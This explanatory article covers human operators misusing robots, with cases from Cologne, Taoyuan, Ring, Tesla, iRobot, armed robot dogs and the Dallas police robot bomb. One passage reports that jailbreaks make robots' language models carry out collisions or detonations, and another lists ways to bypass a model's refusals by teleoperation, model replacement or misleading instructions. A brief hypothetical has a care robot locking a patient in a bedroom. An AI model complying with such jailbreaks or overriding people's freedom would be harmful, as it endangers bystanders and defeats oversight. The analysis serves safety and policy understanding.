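# Misuse of deployed robots by the people who control them, and the safeguards against it

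## What operator misuse is and who can command a robot

Operator misuse occurs when someone with the power to direct a robot deliberately uses it to harm, threaten, spy on or coerce another person, or to break the law. An operator is any person or organisation able to direct a deployed robot or change what it does. Operators include the owner, a user, a worker steering the robot from another city, the fleet company that runs many robots for customers through a central service, and the maker, which builds the robot and usually controls its software updates. Robot safety engineering deals mostly with machines that malfunction or run into people. Much AI safety research deals with model values, the trained dispositions that determine which requests an AI model carries out or refuses. Neither covers operator misuse very well, since the robot may be working perfectly and its model may have had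 no part in what happened. Misuse has become a practical concern because general-purpose robots, which makers sell for many tasks and do not design as weapons, now cost as little as $5,000.

### The Cologne case

An apparent case of operator misuse occurred in Cologne shortly before midnight on 10 October 2026. *Vorfall in Köln* (2026), a summary of the police statement by the German technology site WinFuture, reports that a humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall approached a 16-year-old girl who was standing with two friends outside a fast-food restaurant on the Hohenzollernring. Police allege that the robot touched her buttocks and made thrusting movements. Its 16-year-old owner and a 19-year-old companion were with it, and police suspect them of filming the encounter and streaming it live with commentary. Officers found the pair a little later on the same road, with the robot in the boot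 of a car, and seized the robot and both their phones.

The offence under investigation is *Beleidigung auf sexueller Grundlage*, roughly "sexual insult", which English-language reports have translated as both "defamation" and "sexual harassment". Christoph Bermel, a spokesman for the Cologne police, told the Associated Press that the two teenagers were suspects but had not been charged (*Police confiscate robot that groped 16-year-old girl*, ABC News, 2026). He called the matter "new territory for us". Investigators wanted to know whether the robot's movements were preprogrammed or someone was controlling them in real time.

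The accounts of what happened conflict. *Ermittlungen in Köln* (Knauth, 2026), drawing on German news agency material, reports that one of the streamers posted a short clip on TikTok and claimed the robot had swerved to avoid a man and walked into a young woman by mistake. Longer videos show the robot miming masturbation and sex after the collision. The Associated Press described footage in which two young men escort the robot towards a group of women. It bumps into one and hugs others, and one of the men repeatedly shouts at it and pulls it back after its sexual gestures, while people nearby laugh. The footage alone does not show whether he was restraining a robot that was out of control or whether this was part of the act.

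Some context makes the second reading more likely. Koebler (2026), in *There's Nothing Mysterious or Unusual About the Viral German Sexual Harassment Robot*, identified the machine as an R1, made by the Chinese company Unitree and sold for between $4,900 and $5,900. Koebler also found that the owner and his friends had spent at least a few weeks streaming people's reactions as the robot thrust, danced and walked into shops. The streaming service Twitch temporarily suspended the channel. Koebler takes it as settled that one of the boys used the robot to grab the girl, and scorns the police for treating the incident as a mystery. The scorn is partly fair, because men have long harassed women for a live audience. But the police have to prove who was controlling the robot at that moment, and weeks of pranks are not evidence of that.

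On 14 October, investigators were still trying to establish whether the two youths had deliberately controlled the robot, according to CBS News' *Robot allegedly used to grope teen girl seized by German police*. On 18 October, a Polish account, Spider's Web's *Robot zaatakował nastolatkę i zachowywał się nieobyczajnie. Wkroczyła policja* (2026), still described a suspected assault and a confiscated robot. Since then, neither a charge nor a police finding on whether the youths deliberately controlled the robot appears to have become public.

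The police think that answer could be decisive, Knauth reported. If one of the teenagers was steering the robot by remote control, he chose the touch as it happened. If the robot was replaying a movement that somebody had taught it, he made the choice earlier and then only had to bring the robot to a crowd and start it. The claim of an accident has much force only if the robot was moving by itself, and even then it explains the collision better than the gestures that followed. It is hard to see how the robot could have made those gestures unless somebody had added them or picked them from a menu. The criminal lawyers and ethicists who took up the case agree that the robot is not the guilty party, according to Euronews' *Kölner Roboter-Fall* (2026).

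### What counts as misuse, and what does not

A robot can do the same damage for different reasons, and the reason determines which safeguard would have helped. In an accident, nobody intends harm, as when a humanoid sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table and someone cuts a hand on the broken glass. In an attack by an outsider, someone with no right to control the robot takes control of it, for instance by putting up a printed sign that the robot's model treats as an instruction. A misaligned model pursues something its operators never wanted, like a care robot that has learned to prevent falls and starts locking the patient in the bedroom. In operator misuse, someone who rightfully controls the robot uses it to harm another person, for example by ordering it to stand in a doorway so that a partner cannot leave.

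Cybersecurity, the usual defence against outsiders, does almost nothing to prevent operator misuse. Passwords, encryption and login checks exist to ensure that orders come from an authorised person, and the operator is already authorised. Limits on what operators can do, however, would also restrict an intruder who steals the controls, because the intruder gains an operator's powers.

The definition covers only deliberate misuse, so it excludes some ugly incidents. Earlier in 2026, a Unitree humanoid in Macau walked after an older woman in the street. According to WinFuture, police removed the robot and returned it to its owner, advising them to keep it off the street for the time being. The owner's intent is unclear from the report, so the incident could have been a prank, a careless demonstration or a fault. Carelessness with a robot can be a crime or a civil wrong, but the remedy is mostly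 better engineering and more attention. Most careless owners would welcome both, while a malicious owner will look for a way to turn the safeguards off.

Any illegal use of a robot is misuse, but some legal uses are too. An employer could follow staff around a warehouse with a camera robot in a country where no statute forbids it, and a government could pass a law allowing it to intimidate crowds with robots. Both count as misuse because making an act legal does not protect the people it targets. This definition requires judgement in borderline cases. Filming customers so that a shop robot can avoid bumping into them is not spying, but filming them so that the manager can track a particular ex-employee is, even though the two recordings might look identical.

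### Where it sits among the risks of robots

The fullest account of the wider risks is *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a policy paper on AI systems that perceive and act in the physical world. It sorts the risks into four areas. Physical risks are purposeful and accidental harm. Informational risks are privacy violations and misinformation. Economic risks are lost jobs, inequality and the concentration of power. Social risks include discrimination, unclear liability, unhealthy attachment to robots and large changes in how societies work.

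This scheme has no separate category for operator misuse, which appears in all four areas. The doorway example is purposeful physical harm, or close to it. Under privacy, Perlo and colleagues describe bad actors in governments or corporations who could tap robots' data streams, track people around the clock and use what they learn to suppress dissent. Under misinformation, they imagine a household robot spreading its model developer's propaganda. Their economic risks extend to a robot-assisted coup, and their social risks include physical threats and mass surveillance in the service of an authoritarian state. In each case, the person doing the harm has legitimate, or at least legal, access to the robot.

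The paper sorts by kind of harm because it aims to check existing laws for gaps, which is sensible for that purpose. But for someone judging a particular robot, this hides what they most need to know, which is whether a person misusing it would have to get past a safeguard at all. For purposeful physical harm, the paper's main mechanism, apart from machines built to kill, is jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model abandons its own rules. Research has shown that commercially available robots inherit this weakness from the language models inside them, and Perlo and colleagues cite collisions with people and the detonation of explosives among the tasks an attacker could obtain. But jailbreaking presupposes a guardrail, and an owner with a remote control has none to get past. A buyer who read only about jailbreaks might therefore wrongly conclude that a robot is safe if its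 model reliably refuses harmful requests.

The paper deals mainly with civilian robots and largely leaves aside military and police use, where some of the most powerful operators are. Most of its examples are hypothetical, and many concern accidents or model failures, so it gives little idea of how often operators misuse robots in practice. It does acknowledge that safety needs measures in the model, in the application built around it and in the organisation that deploys it. Operator misuse is perhaps the clearest reason why measures in the model are not enough on their own.

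### How a command reaches the motors

Following one order through a modern humanoid helps show why. The stages are common enough, though robots differ a good deal and many cheap ones lack some of them. Suppose someone says, "Take this glass to my grandmother."

A person gives the robot an order by speaking to it or tapping in an app. Software turns the speech into text and may attach information such as whose account is active and any standing instructions from the maker or the fleet company.

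The AI model receives the text together with images from the cameras. It must identify the glass and the grandmother, and determine what "take" involves. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model for at least part of this work. Given the images and words so far, such a model predicts the next small unit, or token, as a chatbot does, except that some of its tokens stand for movements. Some designs split the work between a larger model that plans and a smaller, faster one that moves the arms. Either way, the output is a short series of targets, such as where the right hand should be over the next second.

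The motion software turns those targets into movements. It works out the joint angles that would bring the hand to the right place, chooses footsteps and keeps the robot upright, revising all this many times a second. In newer humanoids this stage is often a neural network too, trained in simulation to walk without falling over. Its inputs are joint angles, tilt and perhaps contact with the ground, and it has essentially no values.

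Below that is the firmware, the low-level software in the chips that drive the motors. A common rule for each joint is

τ = Kp(q* − q) + Kd(v* − v) + τ₀

where τ is the turning force that the motor should produce, q* and q are the target angle and the actual angle, v* and v are the target speed and the actual speed, and τ₀ is any extra force that the motion software asks for. Kp and Kd are stiffness and damping. If an elbow is 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) short of its target and Kp is 50 newton-metres per radian, the first term alone calls for 10 newton-metres. With Kp at 200 it calls for 40. So when something blocks the arm, a higher Kp makes the arm push harder against it, and the rule is the same whether the obstacle is a cupboard door or a person's chest. The motors then turn electric current into that force.

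A command loses its meaning as it passes down from the model. The model has the word "grandmother" and a picture of her, the motion software has a point in space, and the firmware has an angle. Nothing below the model can tell a pat on the back from a grope, because both are lists of numbers by then, possibly the same list. Engineers can limit force, speed or area at these lower levels, and the limits hold whatever the reason for the command, but they restrict only movement and can't take account of its purpose.

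Commands can also enter at different stages. A handheld remote typically sends them directly to the motion software. A programming interface for developers may do the same, or may send targets straight to individual joints. A model's values can affect only the commands that pass through it, so a robot whose model refuses every cruel request may still have two or three other routes on which no command is refused.

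### Five routes around the model's values

Three of the five routes to misuse described below either bypass the model or change its values. In the other two, the model can still refuse but lacks the information to judge when it should. Jailbreaking is separate because the model considers the harmful request and complies.

**Teleoperation**, the direct control of a robot's movements by a person at a distance, replaces the model's judgement with a human's. The person sees through the robot's cameras and moves, and the robot's arms copy the movement. A model may still help with balance or grip, but it does not judge what the movements are for. Preventing harm then depends on the operator's conscience and on how closely anyone supervises them.

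**Direct motion commands** need less equipment. The operator pushes a joystick, presses a button for a stored gesture or runs a short program. According to Knauth, Unitree advertises that the R1 can act by itself and that people can teach it movements by demonstrating them. A movement learned this way is essentially a recording of how the joints should move over time, and playing it back requires no understanding of what it depicts. The Cologne police named live control and preprogrammed movement as possibilities. Both would fall under this heading or under teleoperation, and neither would have required a model to check the request.

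European drone law addresses the difficulty the police ran into. According to Perlo and colleagues, the EU distinguishes between drones that a pilot flies remotely, automatic drones that follow a preplanned route and autonomous drones that find their own way, but it requires all of them to have a remote pilot who is responsible for each flight. If the machine on the Hohenzollernring had been a drone, investigators would still have wanted to know how it was controlled, but they could have started with the remote pilot, who would have been responsible in any case.

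**Replacing the model or altering its instructions** lets an operator misuse a robot while commands still pass through a model. An operator with enough access can install a model that never refuses, or retrain the existing one on examples of compliance. Openly available robot models and tools, which Perlo and colleagues expect to speed up progress in the field, make it easier for everyone to install such a model. Most deployed models also work under standing instructions that describe where they are and what their job is, and whoever writes those instructions can lie. A model told that it is guarding a closed site where everybody has consented to being followed may follow a frightened person home, even though its values haven't changed. An owner needs some technical skill to make these changes, and may not be able to replace the model at all on robots that accept only software with the maker's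 cryptographic signature. The maker can change the model or its instructions on every robot it has sold with one update.

**Harmless-looking orders with a hidden purpose** require no technical skill. "Go and see if the light is on in the bedroom" is a reasonable request to a household robot, but a jealous husband could use it to find out whether his wife is at home. "Leave this bag outside flat 14" sounds like an ordinary delivery, but the bag may contain something harmful, or a court may have ordered the sender to keep away from flat 14. An operator can also split a plan into orders given on different days or to different robots, so that no single order looks odd. A model with better judgment would help only a little, because the robot often cannot observe the fact that makes an order harmful. A model that treated every such order as suspicious would be useless to the great majority of people,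 who give these orders for innocent reasons.

**Later use of the data** causes harm after the robot has finished its task, when someone opens the stored files for their own purposes. A cleaning robot has to see the flat, and it may store or upload what it saw, including the layout, the faces, the medicine on the bedside table and the hours when nobody is in. Perlo and colleagues point out that a robot, unlike a security camera on a wall, carries its sensors from room to room and can pick up habits and physical preferences that people never agreed to share. The person who misuses the files may be a gig worker whom the maker's contractor pays to label the images, as when pictures from inside homes leaked, or a former partner whose login still works. The model was only asked to vacuum, so it had no harmful request to refuse.

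An operator can easily combine these routes. They might use innocent-seeming orders to learn when a neighbour goes out, then control the robot with a joystick to carry out the rest of the plan. The routes also require different kinds of access, which is more useful to know when assessing a robot. Almost anyone in the household can give a misleading order, but replacing the model requires control of the software, and only a company, or someone with power over one, can harvest recordings from ten thousand homes.

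### Who holds which controls

Home robots with remote workers are a clear example of how several parties can control one machine. The company 1X began taking advance orders for its humanoid robot NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. 1X planned for NEO to do some chores by itself and for owners to book sessions in which a 1X employee would steer it through chores it had not learned. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried the robot before the launch, a person controlled it during the chores she watched.

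In a typical session of this kind, the owner picks a task and a time in the app and approves the connection. The worker, in a remote office, puts on a virtual-reality headset that shows the view from the robot's cameras and holds a controller in each hand. When the worker reaches forward, so does the robot. The company can record the whole session and has a strong reason to, because vision-language-action models learn from recordings that pair camera footage with what a competent human did next. Remote work therefore gives the company training data as well as a service to sell, so companies will probably not give it up as soon as their robots can manage without it.

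At the launch, 1X said that workers could not connect without the owner's approval, that owners could mark parts of the home as off limits, and that software could blur the people in the picture. These are sensible protections against a prying worker, but they don't protect the owner from 1X, which writes and updates the software they all run in.

People also change roles during the day. Someone who bought the robot may operate it in the morning, then be in the room with it in the afternoon while a stranger controls it remotely. During that session, the owner has a stop button but must also place a good deal of trust in the stranger. Guests and children may be bystanders throughout, meaning that they are near the robot but do not control it and have not agreed to its presence. Remote operation does provide a safeguard that people tend to overlook, because an owner who wants the robot to hurt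 a guest during a session has to persuade the remote operator, who can refuse, end the session and call the police.

The table shows what each operator can typically do. Designs and contracts vary, so each cell needs checking for any particular robot.

| Operator | Steer it | See through its cameras | Change its software | Switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User (household member, employee on site) | Yes, by voice, app or handheld remote | Often, if the app has a live view | Settings only | Yes, at the robot |
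| Owner | Yes, and decides who else may | Usually, live or from recordings | Settings and new skills; everything, with full system access | Yes, at the robot and often by app |
| Remote worker | Yes, for the length of a session | Yes, for the length of a session, perhaps with people blurred | No | Can stop its movements during a session |
| Fleet company | Yes, by assigning tasks or workers | Yes, often including stored recordings | Tasks and settings; more if the maker allows it | Yes, remotely |
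| Maker | Yes, if it has kept remote access or adds it in an update | Yes, if the robot uploads images or allows remote support | Yes, at every level | Yes, if the robot is online |
| Model supplier | Indirectly, through how the model responds to orders | Only images that the robot sends to the supplier's servers | The model only | Can withdraw a model that runs on its servers, which leaves the motors working |
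| State | Its own robots directly; others by ordering a company to act | By demanding data from a company, or seizing the robot | By ordering the maker or supplier to do it, where the law allows | By seizing it, or by order to a company |

Full system access, in the owner's row, means the owner can change any software on the robot, including its safeguards. Researchers and hobbyists have good reasons to want it, but it gives them nearly as much control over the robot as its maker has.

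One company can fill several rows of the table. 1X builds NEO, develops models for it and employs the people who steer it, so a customer who distrusts the company in one of those roles has to distrust it in all three. One robot can also involve several companies. A warehouse might lease robots from a fleet company that buys them from a maker that rents its model from a fourth firm, and a single harmful movement could then trace back to four companies and a user. German law places strict liability for highly automated cars on the vehicle's "keeper", an owner-like figure, and Perlo and colleagues think this overlooks the relations between manufacturer, software updater, operator and owner. The rule ensures that somebody pays the victims of an accident, but it doesn't identify anyone below the second row of the table who could have misused the machine.

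The columns for software and cameras deserve more suspicion than the column for steering. A teenager with a joystick can harass the people within reach of one robot, usually in front of witnesses. Someone at the maker who can push an update, or an official who can compel that person to push it, can change every robot of that model at once without anybody in the room noticing. Locking the robot so that its owner can no longer alter it or make it do certain things is the most obvious remedy for cases like Cologne, but it increases dependence on the maker, which controls the lock in nearly every current design. The owner, the guest and the girl on the pavement have no way of checking on that company.

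## What owners and companies have done with robots

Outside the police and the military, most publicly documented operator misuse involves people looking through robots' cameras. The public record comes from a few court judgments, regulators' complaints, leaks to journalists, research interviews and videos that the people responsible posted themselves.

### The robot vacuum in Taoyuan

The most detailed case comes from Taiwan. A couple spent their weekends at a flat in Taoyuan registered in the wife's name. In September 2023 the husband began to suspect she was having an affair. That December he opened the app of the flat's robot vacuum on his phone and watched his wife and another man through its camera. He recorded some of what he saw.

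He sued them both for violating his rights as a husband. In a civil judgment of 29 November 2024, the Taoyuan District Court, 臺灣桃園地方法院 (2024), ordered them to pay him NT$500,000 (about US$16,000), a quarter of what he had asked for. The wife argued that the footage was illegal and that the judge should disregard it, but the judge admitted it, reasoning that affairs happen in secret, proof is hard to get, and a spouse's privacy must give way somewhat to the duty of fidelity. The judge also thought the intrusion very slight. The wife knew about the vacuum and had agreed to it, and the husband had not installed any other device. The camera pointed only forwards, and the video link cut out after a while unless he tapped the screen again. She could also have switched the function off or removed the machine.

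She filed her own complaint. The same court convicted him of recording sexual images of another person without cause and sentenced him to five months, subject to appeal, according to an August 2026 report by 沈繼昌, *「小王前脫光擁抱」被掃地機器人錄下 人妻反控老公偷拍勝訴*. The charge concerned a recording from 24 December 2023 in which she walks naked through the flat.

In his defence, he argued that his wife had bought the vacuum, that a living room is not a bathroom, and that the machine gives a voice prompt and shows lights when it starts up and when it records. Two civil courts had also found the footage necessary. According to the reporter 魏思霖's *掃地機器人抓姦，罰15萬貴嗎？* (2026), the criminal court answered that the app let him see the room without recording, and that he pressed the record button only after he had seen a strange man there. It also said that a voice prompt does not prove that she heard it, and that hearing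 it would not have meant consenting to a naked recording. The court accepted that people may gather evidence to defend their rights but held that the means must be proportionate, according to the broadcaster 三立新聞網's *妻脫光光見小王！「掃地機器人」變目擊者 尪獲賠50萬「1舉動」遭判刑* (2026).

English-language accounts have probably overstated the penalty. Fradella, Grispos and Joun (2026) write in *Your robotic vacuum is a witness* that the court jailed him for five months and fined him roughly $4,700. But the court allowed him to pay NT$1,000 a day instead of going to prison. Five months at that rate comes to NT$150,000, or roughly $4,700, so the reported fine appears to be the amount he could pay to avoid prison.

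Fradella and colleagues call both rulings defensible, and they are, because the civil court had to decide whether it could use the footage and the criminal court whether to punish the man who made it. The description "very slight" is still hard to accept. According to messages in the civil judgment, the wife told her husband on 25 November that she had changed the code on the front door, and on 28 December she asked him to disconnect from the vacuum. In the month between, he could look around her living room from his phone, although she had apparently tried to shut him out. He dated all the footage he relied on to three days in that month. He said he had opened the app to talk to her, which can explain the first of those days at most.

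The woman he harmed owned the flat and, by his own account, the robot. He was a user whose login still worked. Giving owners more control would have helped her only if she had thought to use it a month earlier.

The vacuum's AI did very little in the Taiwan case. The husband did the watching and pressed the button himself, and a remote-controlled toy with the same camera would have served him about as well. The OECD's *Taiwan Man Jailed for Using Robot Vacuum's AI* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its AI incident monitor, counts the case as an incident because the vacuum navigates by itself and records video and audio.

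### Partners and connected homes

Researchers had described this kind of abuse years earlier, mostly with devices that cannot move. For *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Diana Freed and colleagues spoke to 89 people, both survivors of partner abuse and professionals who help them. Most of the attacks they heard about were technically simple. Like the Taiwanese husband, a common type of abuser in the study logged in with a valid password and used the same screens and buttons as everybody else. The paper calls this type a "UI-bound adversary" (UI is short for user interface).

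Abusers can use smart home devices to control their partners as well as to watch them. Nellie Bowles of The New York Times reported on this abuse in 2018, drawing on more than 30 interviews with victims, lawyers, shelter workers and emergency responders. One woman's air conditioner kept switching off, another's front door code changed every day, and a third kept hearing the doorbell when nobody was there. Often one partner, usually the man, had installed the devices and controlled the accounts. The other might not know which app controlled what, and could sound delusional when describing the problem to the police.

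Sophie Stephenson and colleagues (2023) later interviewed 20 people with first-hand or second-hand experience of such abuse. The 39 instances they collected involved devices ranging from hidden location trackers to thermostats and light bulbs, and AI played essentially no part in them.

These studies explain how the abuse works much better than how common it is, because researchers tend to find participants through support services and abuse cases. The studies also involve devices such as thermostats rather than robots, but the arrangement of accounts carries over to robots, with one person in a household holding the controls and the others living with the device. A home robot with a camera and arms would let that person do more with the controls.

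### Weapons on robot dogs

Private experiments with weapons have attracted far more attention but have apparently done less harm so far. In February 2021 MSCHF, an art collective in Brooklyn, mounted a paintball gun on Spot, the four-legged robot that Boston Dynamics sells mainly for industrial work. MSCHF advertised the event, which took place in a mock gallery full of the collective's own art. Members of the public took turns using their phones to drive the robot and to aim and fire the gun, while Spot's software handled the walking.

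MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on a robot it had bought from Boston Dynamics, even though the company's terms of sale forbid customers to use its robots as weapons, or to harm or intimidate any person or animal. Boston Dynamics had also publicly condemned the plan before the event. Calling the event misuse is a stretch, since the paint hit walls and artworks and MSCHF presented it as a warning about where such robots were heading.

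The following year a Russian hoverbike entrepreneur posted a video of a robot dog, apparently a Unitree, firing a submachine gun at targets in the snow. The recoil pushed it back on its legs with every burst. Boston Dynamics later announced a joint pledge with other makers not to arm their robots. Its statement complained of "makeshift efforts to weaponize commercially available robots" by a small number of people, whom it did not name.

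By 2024, people could buy a robot that was already armed. Throwflame, an Ohio company, began selling a robot dog with a flamethrower on its back for $9,420. The owner steers it remotely and can shoot a flame about nine metres. Throwflame suggested using it to clear snow, control wildfires and entertain people. Most American states allow private individuals to own flamethrowers.

News coverage of these three machines described no injuries, but they show that owners can arm a robot with parts as simple as a bracket, a trigger mechanism and a remote control. Nobody had to persuade an AI model to help, because a person decided when to fire and the robot's software only had to keep it balanced.

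### Company staff and other people's footage

Companies have mostly got into trouble over what they let their staff and contractors see. In 2020, test versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum took pictures inside the homes of people who had agreed to try them. Workers at a contractor, Scale AI, labelled the objects in such pictures so that iRobot could train its object-recognition software. Some of these workers, in Venezuela, posted images in private groups on Facebook and other platforms. One showed a woman on a toilet, and another a child lying on a hallway floor. The public found out in December 2022, after MIT Technology Review obtained 15 of the images.

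iRobot replied that the testers had signed agreements and that the machines carried a label warning of video recording. It also said it would end its relationship with the contractor responsible for the leak. Several testers later told the magazine that they felt misled, because they hadn't realised that people would look at the pictures. As Fradella and colleagues stress, the leak required no hacking and came out of the ordinary process for training such software. Here AI did matter, though only as the reason why the pictures left the home in the first place.

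The iRobot case is an imperfect example of operator misuse because the labellers could not direct the vacuums, and iRobot, which could, did not intend the leak. The labellers seem to have treated the pictures as something to chat about. The leak was still a serious breach, and the distinction probably matters little to the woman pictured in the bathroom.

Two cases involving related devices, car cameras and home security cameras, come closer to deliberate spying. The staff who watched the footage could not move the cameras, so the cases are evidence more about companies' access to footage than about robots.

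In April 2023 Reuters reported, based on interviews with nine former employees, that groups of Tesla staff had shared recordings from customers' car cameras on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. One clip showed a naked man approaching his car. Another, which spread quickly through an office in San Mateo, California, showed a Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle. Tesla collected the recordings to help train its driver-assistance software and had employees label them. It had told customers their recordings would remain anonymous, but seven of the former employees said their software could show where a recording was made. Reuters did not obtain any of the images, so its account depends on the former employees' memories.

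**Ring.** In May 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Ring, Amazon's home security company. It alleged that over about three months in 2017 an employee had watched thousands of videos from the cameras of at least 81 women, choosing cameras in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. At the time, every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could open any customer's videos, even if their work didn't require it. When a colleague reported the man, a supervisor first replied that it was normal for an engineer to look at so many accounts. The supervisor took the report seriously only after noticing that he was watching only videos of "pretty girls". Ring denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $5.8 million to settle the case, which also covered break-ins to customers' accounts by outsiders.

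The supervisor's first reaction in the Ring case shows that spying can look like ordinary work at a company whose engineers view footage all day. Passwords would not have stopped the employee, and a log of who opened which file would not have either, unless somebody had also asked why he needed the file.

### Humanoids and remote workers

The incidents with humanoids in Cologne and Macau are more recent and less clearly misuse. Both happened in public, in front of witnesses with phones, which may be why they became news, and they may not be typical of how owners misuse humanoids.

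Warnings that remote workers could misuse home robots are easier to find than proven cases. For instance, Komando's podcast episode *$8K robot butler comes with hidden stranger* (July 2026) drew attention to fine print that may allow a person to look through a home robot's cameras. The episode's description mentions no misuse. The cases at Ring and Tesla are probably the best available guide to what could go wrong. A worker who steers a humanoid through someone's bedroom sees at least as much as Ring's engineer did, and can also use the robot's hands.

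### How far the cases can be trusted as a sample

Spying and harassment are much better documented than violence by private robot owners. Part of this gap must reflect a real difference in how often they happen, because a private owner using a robot dog to shoot someone would be widely reported, whereas most spying stays hidden. The Taiwanese footage became public because the man took it to court himself, the iRobot images because somebody passed them to a journalist, and the Ring employee's viewing because a colleague spoke up. Spying therefore probably makes up a larger share of actual misuse than of reported misuse.

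Violent misuse of robots has mostly involved drones. Mexican drug cartels have dropped explosives from modified commercial drones, and cases like these are a better starting point for assessing a flying robot than the record of household robots. Ground robots are slower and more expensive, and many still can't get past a locked door or a flight of stairs, which may be why criminals have shown less interest in them.

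Almost none of these cases required hacking. The husband had a login, MSCHF had bought its robot, and the staff at Tesla and Ring had access through their jobs. In May 2024, by contrast, strangers hacked Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities and shouted racist abuse through the speakers. Better security would have protected those owners, but it would not have helped the wife in Taoyuan.

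These cases don't establish how often people misuse robots. Companies have sold tens of millions of robot vacuums, and nobody knows how many people have used one to watch a partner. Dividing the handful of court cases by the number of machines sold would give a tiny figure that mostly reflects how rarely victims find out. The cases also don't establish which makers are worse, because a popular brand will appear more often even if its safeguards are as good as its competitors'.

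### What robots add to ordinary tools

Taiwan's courts have dealt with the same kind of spying done by simpler means than robots. Their cases allow an unusually direct test of the objection that robot misuse doesn't need its own report because people can misuse any tool, as when they stalk each other with phones or hit each other with hammers.

Taiwan's High Court (臺灣高等法院) gave a suspended three-month sentence to a wife who used an unidentified recording device in the marital bedroom to film her husband having sex with another woman. MyJoyOnline reports a three-month sentence for a man who hid one camera under the piano and another beside the computer in the bedroom. 魏思霖 describes a husband who hid a pinhole camera in a tissue box in the bathroom and, after someone found and removed it, put another in the ceiling. He got four months, though neither camera recorded anything. The man with the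 robot vacuum got five months, so the courts seem to have treated his robot roughly as they treat a hidden camera. That seems about right as far as the harm to the victim goes.

The robot did make the spying easier, though. The man with the tissue box had to buy a camera, enter the room and hide the camera, and someone found it. The vacuum was already in the living room with the wife's agreement, and her husband could use it from anywhere with a phone signal. The civil court treated her knowledge of the machine as a reason to consider the intrusion slight. It is at least as good a reason to worry, because people look for hidden cameras but don't suspect a vacuum in its dock.

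**Mobility** mattered little in the vacuum case. The civil court found that all the pictures came from the same angle, so a fixed camera could have taken them. Mobility would matter more with a robot that can open doors, follow someone who leaves the room or carry something. A robot dog can carry a gun round a corner without its owner, although an ordinary gun would still be more practical for most attackers because it is cheaper and robot dogs can fall over.

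Distance from the victim probably makes some people more willing to do harm. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, 65% of participants gave what they believed was the highest electric shock when the victim was in another room, but only 30% did when they had to press the victim's hand onto the shock plate. Those participants were following an experimenter's orders, unlike a teenager with a joystick, so the figures don't transfer directly. Distance also protects the operator from being hit back and can make it harder to prove who was in control. A robot that sometimes moves by itself also gives the operator an excuse that someone using his own hands wouldn't have, because the police have to check a claim that the robot swerved to avoid a passer-by.

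The largest difference is the number of devices one person can misuse, and so far only companies control large numbers of them. A peeping Tom can watch one window at a time, but a Ring employee watched at least 81 women's cameras from his desk because the company had gathered the footage in one place. Moving many robots at once is harder than watching many cameras, because each robot needs a person or autonomous software to steer it. Someone who wanted fifty robots to follow fifty people would currently need many helpers, any of whom might refuse or tell others. An AI model that could steer the robots would remove the need for helpers, so whether it refused would matter much more than it did in any of these cases.

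## Robots in the hands of police, armies and governments

A government can legally do things with a robot that would put a private owner in prison. A police killing may be lawful if the person was an immediate threat and milder measures would not have worked. A fixed limit on a robot's force can't account for those conditions. Many people would also accept using a robot to stop a gunman, so police forces and armies will want exceptions to safeguards that suit a household robot.

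Governments write many of those exceptions. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The US defence department's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review most such weapons before anyone builds or fields them, but it lets the deputy secretary waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Governments can also buy thousands of robots, and unlike a lone stalker, they don't have to recruit helpers because they already employ people who could help.

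### Dallas, July 2016

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, shot and killed five police officers at the end of a protest in downtown Dallas. The police later killed him with a bomb-disposal robot, which no US police department had done before, according to KFYO.

Johnson had shot his way into El Centro College. He ended up wounded at the end of a hallway, the Dallas Observer reported. He told police that he wanted to kill white people, especially white officers, and that he had planted explosives in the building. Police therefore kept their distance at first, according to EBSCO's *Shooting of Police Officers, Dallas (2016)*, though they found no explosives there. After hours of failed negotiation, the police chief, David Brown, decided to send in a robot carrying about a pound of C4, a plastic explosive. Silverman (2016) identified the robot as a Remotec Andros Mark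 V-A1 in *Dallas Police Records on Robot Bomb*, a journalist's request for the files. Officers drove it by remote control, with no AI model involved, to a spot near Johnson and set off the charge, which killed him.

Brown said that negotiations had failed and that the other options would have exposed officers to grave danger. A grand jury declined to bring charges on 31 January 2018. The review was routine, since a grand jury must examine every police shooting, as the prosecutor explained in CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. The authorities withheld the negotiation transcripts, ballistic reports and other evidence, according to KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018). Outsiders therefore can't check how hard the police tried to persuade Johnson to surrender. The length of the standoff is also uncertain.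 EBSCO's account has police cornering him at around midnight and negotiating until about 2:30 a.m., while the Dallas Observer puts the standoff at more than four hours.

Those who defend the killing say the method made no moral or legal difference. The law professor Seth Stoughton told The Atlantic at the time that once the police may lawfully kill someone, how they do it probably doesn't matter legally. A police sniper with a clear view could have shot Johnson, and few people would have objected. Sending officers down the hallway might have led to more deaths.

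Critics reply that using a robot can weaken the justification for killing a suspect. Police may generally use deadly force against an immediate threat to officers or others, but a robot lets the officers stay behind a wall. If they are safe there and the suspect is contained, they may have time to wait, or to send the robot in with a phone or tear gas. Explosives are also less precise than a bullet and can injure people in the next room.

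That objection is weak in Johnson's case, because he had a rifle, had just killed five people and said he had bombs. The decision looks defensible based on public information. But Brown's team improvised the method during the standoff and had no policy on when a robot may kill. Another police chief may consider using the same method against someone much less dangerous.

### San Francisco writes a policy and withdraws it

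In 2022, San Francisco's supervisors, the city's elected legislators, debated whether to let police use robots to kill, which the city's police had not yet done. The debate arose from a California law, AB 481, which requires police to list their military equipment and its uses, and requires elected local officials to approve a policy for using it (Symon, 2022, *SF Board of Supervisors Reverses Ruling On Police Using Robots*). During drafting, the supervisor Aaron Peskin added a sentence forbidding the police to use robots as force against any person. The police department replaced it with one allowing robots to kill when the risk to life was imminent and outweighed any other option.

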